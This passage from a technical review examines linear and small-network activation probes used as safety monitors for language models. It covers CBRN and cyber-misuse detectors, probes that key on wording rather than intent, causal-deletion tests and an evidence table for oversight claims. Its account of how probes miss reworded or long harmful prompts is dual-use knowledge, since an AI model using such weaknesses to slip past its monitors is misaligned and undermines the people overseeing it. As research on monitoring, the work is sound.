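The selected probe caught 91% of the short harmful requests and flagged 7% of the harmless security questions. A probe that detected only the topic of cybersecurity would have flagged both at about the same rate, so this one had learned something closer to intent, as far as the wording reveals it. The probe still raised almost ten times as many false alarms on harmless security questions as on ordinary coding prompts, which shows that the topic also affected its score.

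The researchers trained both probes on short prompts, and the results for very long prompts show how badly a change in the data can affect a probe. The linear probe averages its score over all tokens, so a short passage in a long text has little effect on it. The selected probe uses the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, which fixed most of the problem. It is also a small neural network, so its success doesn't show that harmful intent is linearly decodable.

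The weighted error counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare. Flash had a lower weighted error than the probe, so "comparable", the word Kramár and colleagues use elsewhere, is more accurate than their caption saying that the probe outperforms language models. The probe's main advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Sending Flash the 8% of inputs on which the probe was least certain gave a lower error than either achieved alone, though the margins of error were wide.

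Cunningham and colleagues describe an Anthropic system for detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at every layer while the model processes the conversation and while it writes its answer. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

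The probe adds little computation because the model has already produced the activations. In the researchers' worked example, a probe on 46 layers with 4,096 coordinates each needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

The researchers tested the system on real traffic for a month from December 2025. The probe flagged about 5.5% of the traffic for further checking, and the full system marked 0.05% for refusal, or about 1 in 110 of the exchanges the probe had flagged. Some of those refusals would have been mistakes, so the share of the probe's flagged exchanges that were harmful may be even lower.

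The clearest benefit of the probe is that it reduces the computation needed for monitoring. Monitoring with it took 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's earlier system, which used no probes, compared with 27.8% for a two-stage system without the probe. The improvement in refusals is harder to judge. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the earlier system added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, but the refusal figure represents only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier system refused 0.073% of traffic, and the two-stage system without the probe refused 0.036%.

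In a test on Claude Sonnet 4, a similar probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which suggests that topic affects the probe's score too. But the errors of a probe and a classifier overlapped less than the errors of two classifiers, which helps explain why combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers.

### What the probe responds to

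Other probes have failed much more clearly to separate harm from wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token's activation to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same datasets, but they detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two new collections.

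To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers asked GPT-4o to make the harmful requests harmless while keeping their phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. After GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions of two of the datasets, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them correctly. Alarming words also misled the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions like "How to kill a Python process". A simple classifier based on word counts did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets.

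Three of the same models recognised 96.5% to 99.8% of the harmful requests when asked directly. The models could therefore distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the probes had learned an easier distinction. Wang and colleagues conclude that learning shallow patterns is inherent in probing. Their evidence doesn't support such a general claim, because their harmful and harmless examples came from different datasets, a confound discussed earlier. Google's probes, which had harmless lookalikes in their training data, did much better on this kind of test.

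Where the probe reads the activations also matters. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction to classify the user's message and applied the probe at the end of that instruction. In tests of three models on datasets left out of the probes' training, the instruction raised the average AUROC by up to about four points on a 100-point scale. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as asking it to choose between "malicious" and "benign", so David and Fomin don't claim that the probe reads harmfulness itself.

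Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced which parts of a model's computation feed into a probe. They approximated the output of each feed-forward block in Gemma-2-2B as

f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a fixed direction and each f measures how active the corresponding feature is. Only a small share of the features are active at once, which makes them easier to interpret than neurons. If a probe's score is θ·h, then feature 1 directly adds f₁(θ·d₁) to it. The researchers also traced how earlier features affect the score by activating later ones.

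For a probe that detects sentiment in film reviews, the most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 prompts. It was almost equally active on positive and negative reviews, so Palit and colleagues suggest that it detects the domain of the text instead of the sentiment. Within film reviews, such a feature shifts every score by about the same amount, so it does little harm. On other text, the feature might be inactive, and a threshold set on film reviews would then be wrong.

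The toxicity probe relied heavily on two features in the first layer, one for insults about intelligence and one for slurs and swear words. A probe like this could easily flag a harassment report that quotes an insult. One of the main features behind the truthfulness probe responded to place names, probably because many false statements in the data put a city in the wrong country. These results come from a small model and depend on how well the features approximate the model, but they show that we can sometimes find out what a probe responds to, which we can't learn from its accuracy score.

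### Does a monitor need a causal check?

Researchers can test a probe's direction by checking whether it detects the label on new inputs, whether adding it to the activations changes the model's behaviour (steering), and whether deleting it weakens that behaviour. One proposal is to require the deletion test for any probe used as a safety monitor, because a direction can pass the other two tests even if the model doesn't use it. The probe may be detecting something that only accompanies the behaviour, such as formal language. If an update to the model breaks that correlation, the monitor could fail without anyone noticing.

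Palit and colleagues tested whether the model chose its next token using the same features as their toxicity probe. When they removed features that contributed only to the probe's score, the score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, but the most likely next token didn't change in any prompt. Removing features that contributed only to the choice of next token changed that token in every prompt and lowered the probe's score by 0.7.

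The second half of that result is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers had picked those features for their effect on the next token. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's own features changed the next token in 25% of prompts. A single token is also a narrow measure of behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) adds a random control and reports that removing features the probe shared with the model changed the output much more often than removing the same number of random features or features that only the probe used.

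A monitor can still work well by detecting a by-product, as a smoke alarm detects smoke. The hallucination neurons described in an earlier section predicted errors within a domain, even though zeroing them did not clearly change the error rate.

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) tests how much a monitor gains from reading the computation that produced the behaviour. It compares monitors given the original activations with monitors trained on activations from a different run of the same model, which shared visible properties of the original transcript but not the exact computation. The second group recovered most of the performance, so much of what a monitor needs seems to be available without the original computation. Monitors with the original activations still did slightly but consistently better, and the advantage could be larger for inputs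 where rewording changed the model's behaviour.

How much we need a causal check depends on what we want to monitor. A topic monitor doesn't need one, because the topic of a question is a fact about the text. Tests on new sources and harmless lookalikes would tell us more. A causal check matters more when we monitor the model's own behaviour, because the probe may be detecting a by-product that doesn't always accompany the behaviour. For example, a probe for wrong answers that detects unfamiliar subjects instead would miss errors on familiar ones. Evidence that the model uses the signal gives us some reason to expect the probe to work in new situations, though we would still have to test it there.

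We also can't reject a monitor just because it fails the deletion test, since deleting one direction usually leaves other copies of the label that the model may be using.

### Readable information that the model doesn't act on

We can correct a model through the direction a probe finds only if that direction has a causal effect on the model's output. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a model this way in *Interpretability without actionability*, using 400 patient messages, including 144 that doctors had judged hazardous. Going by keywords in its replies, Qwen2.5-7B recognised the danger in 65 of the 144 (45%), but a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982.

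The researchers then tried to make the model notice the hazards it had missed. They took the difference between its average activations on hazards it had recognised and on those it had missed, and added a multiple of this difference to its activations. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 misses but turned 4 of the 65 correct detections into misses. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected 5 misses, while adding a random direction corrected 7. In another experiment, they set the activations of 20 features associated with hazards to typical values for recognised hazards, which changed none of the model's detections.

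These failures show that being able to read hazards from the activations didn't give the researchers a reliable way to make the model report them. They don't directly test the probe's direction, which separated hazardous from harmless messages, because the steering direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with it.

Basu and colleagues describe a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its behaviour, which they get by subtracting the model's 45% detection rate from the probe's 98.2% AUROC. These are different measures, because AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks pairs of messages, without a threshold. A fairer comparison would set the probe's threshold so that it raised as many false alarms as the model. If the probe's scores were normally distributed with the same spread for messages with and without hazards, it would catch about 97% of hazards at that threshold, so the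 gap would still be large.

The dataset raises a more serious question. A doctor wrote half of the messages, and 132 of those 200 were hazardous. The other 200 were real messages from patients, and only 12 of them were hazardous. A classifier that recognised only whether a message was invented would have an AUROC of

(132 × 188 + ½ × (132 × 68 + 12 × 188)) / (144 × 256) = 0.83

The probe did better than that. Its AUROC of 0.982 means that it misordered only about 660 of the 36,864 possible pairs. Even if both messages in every misordered pair came from the same source, it would have ordered 94% of same-source pairs correctly, so the source can't explain most of its success. But a clinic would need to know the AUROC on real messages, and only 2,256 pairs consist of two real messages. If all the errors were among those, that AUROC would be 0.71.

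The wording of the messages may also have helped the probe, which averaged activations over all tokens and already reached 0.954 at layer 3. The probe learned from the doctors' labels, so it may be detecting hazards that the model itself didn't identify. The results therefore don't establish that the model knew about the hazards and left them out of its replies. The gap could still be useful for monitoring, because a probe that catches hazards missing from the replies could send those messages to a nurse, even if nobody can use it to fix the replies.

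### What each oversight claim requires

A developer, auditor or regulator might make any of the following claims on the strength of a probe. They need quite different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence required | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| This input concerns virology | Few misses and few false alarms at the threshold in use, on new sources, formats and lengths, including similar text from other subjects | High accuracy on held-out questions from the training datasets |
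| The model relies on this signal | Removing the signal changes behaviour more than matched random removals do, new probes can no longer read it, and copying it between inputs changes behaviour as predicted | An accurate probe, or successful steering alone |
| The capability has been removed | The model fails on reworded questions, new formats and facts not used in the removal, and relearns the domain no faster than a model that never trained on it | A refusal, or a probe that no longer detects the domain |
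| The capability can be switched off separately | Disabling a specified part removes the capability by the tests above, while neighbouring subjects and general ability remain close to their original level | A readable domain label, or a small difference in damage between domains |
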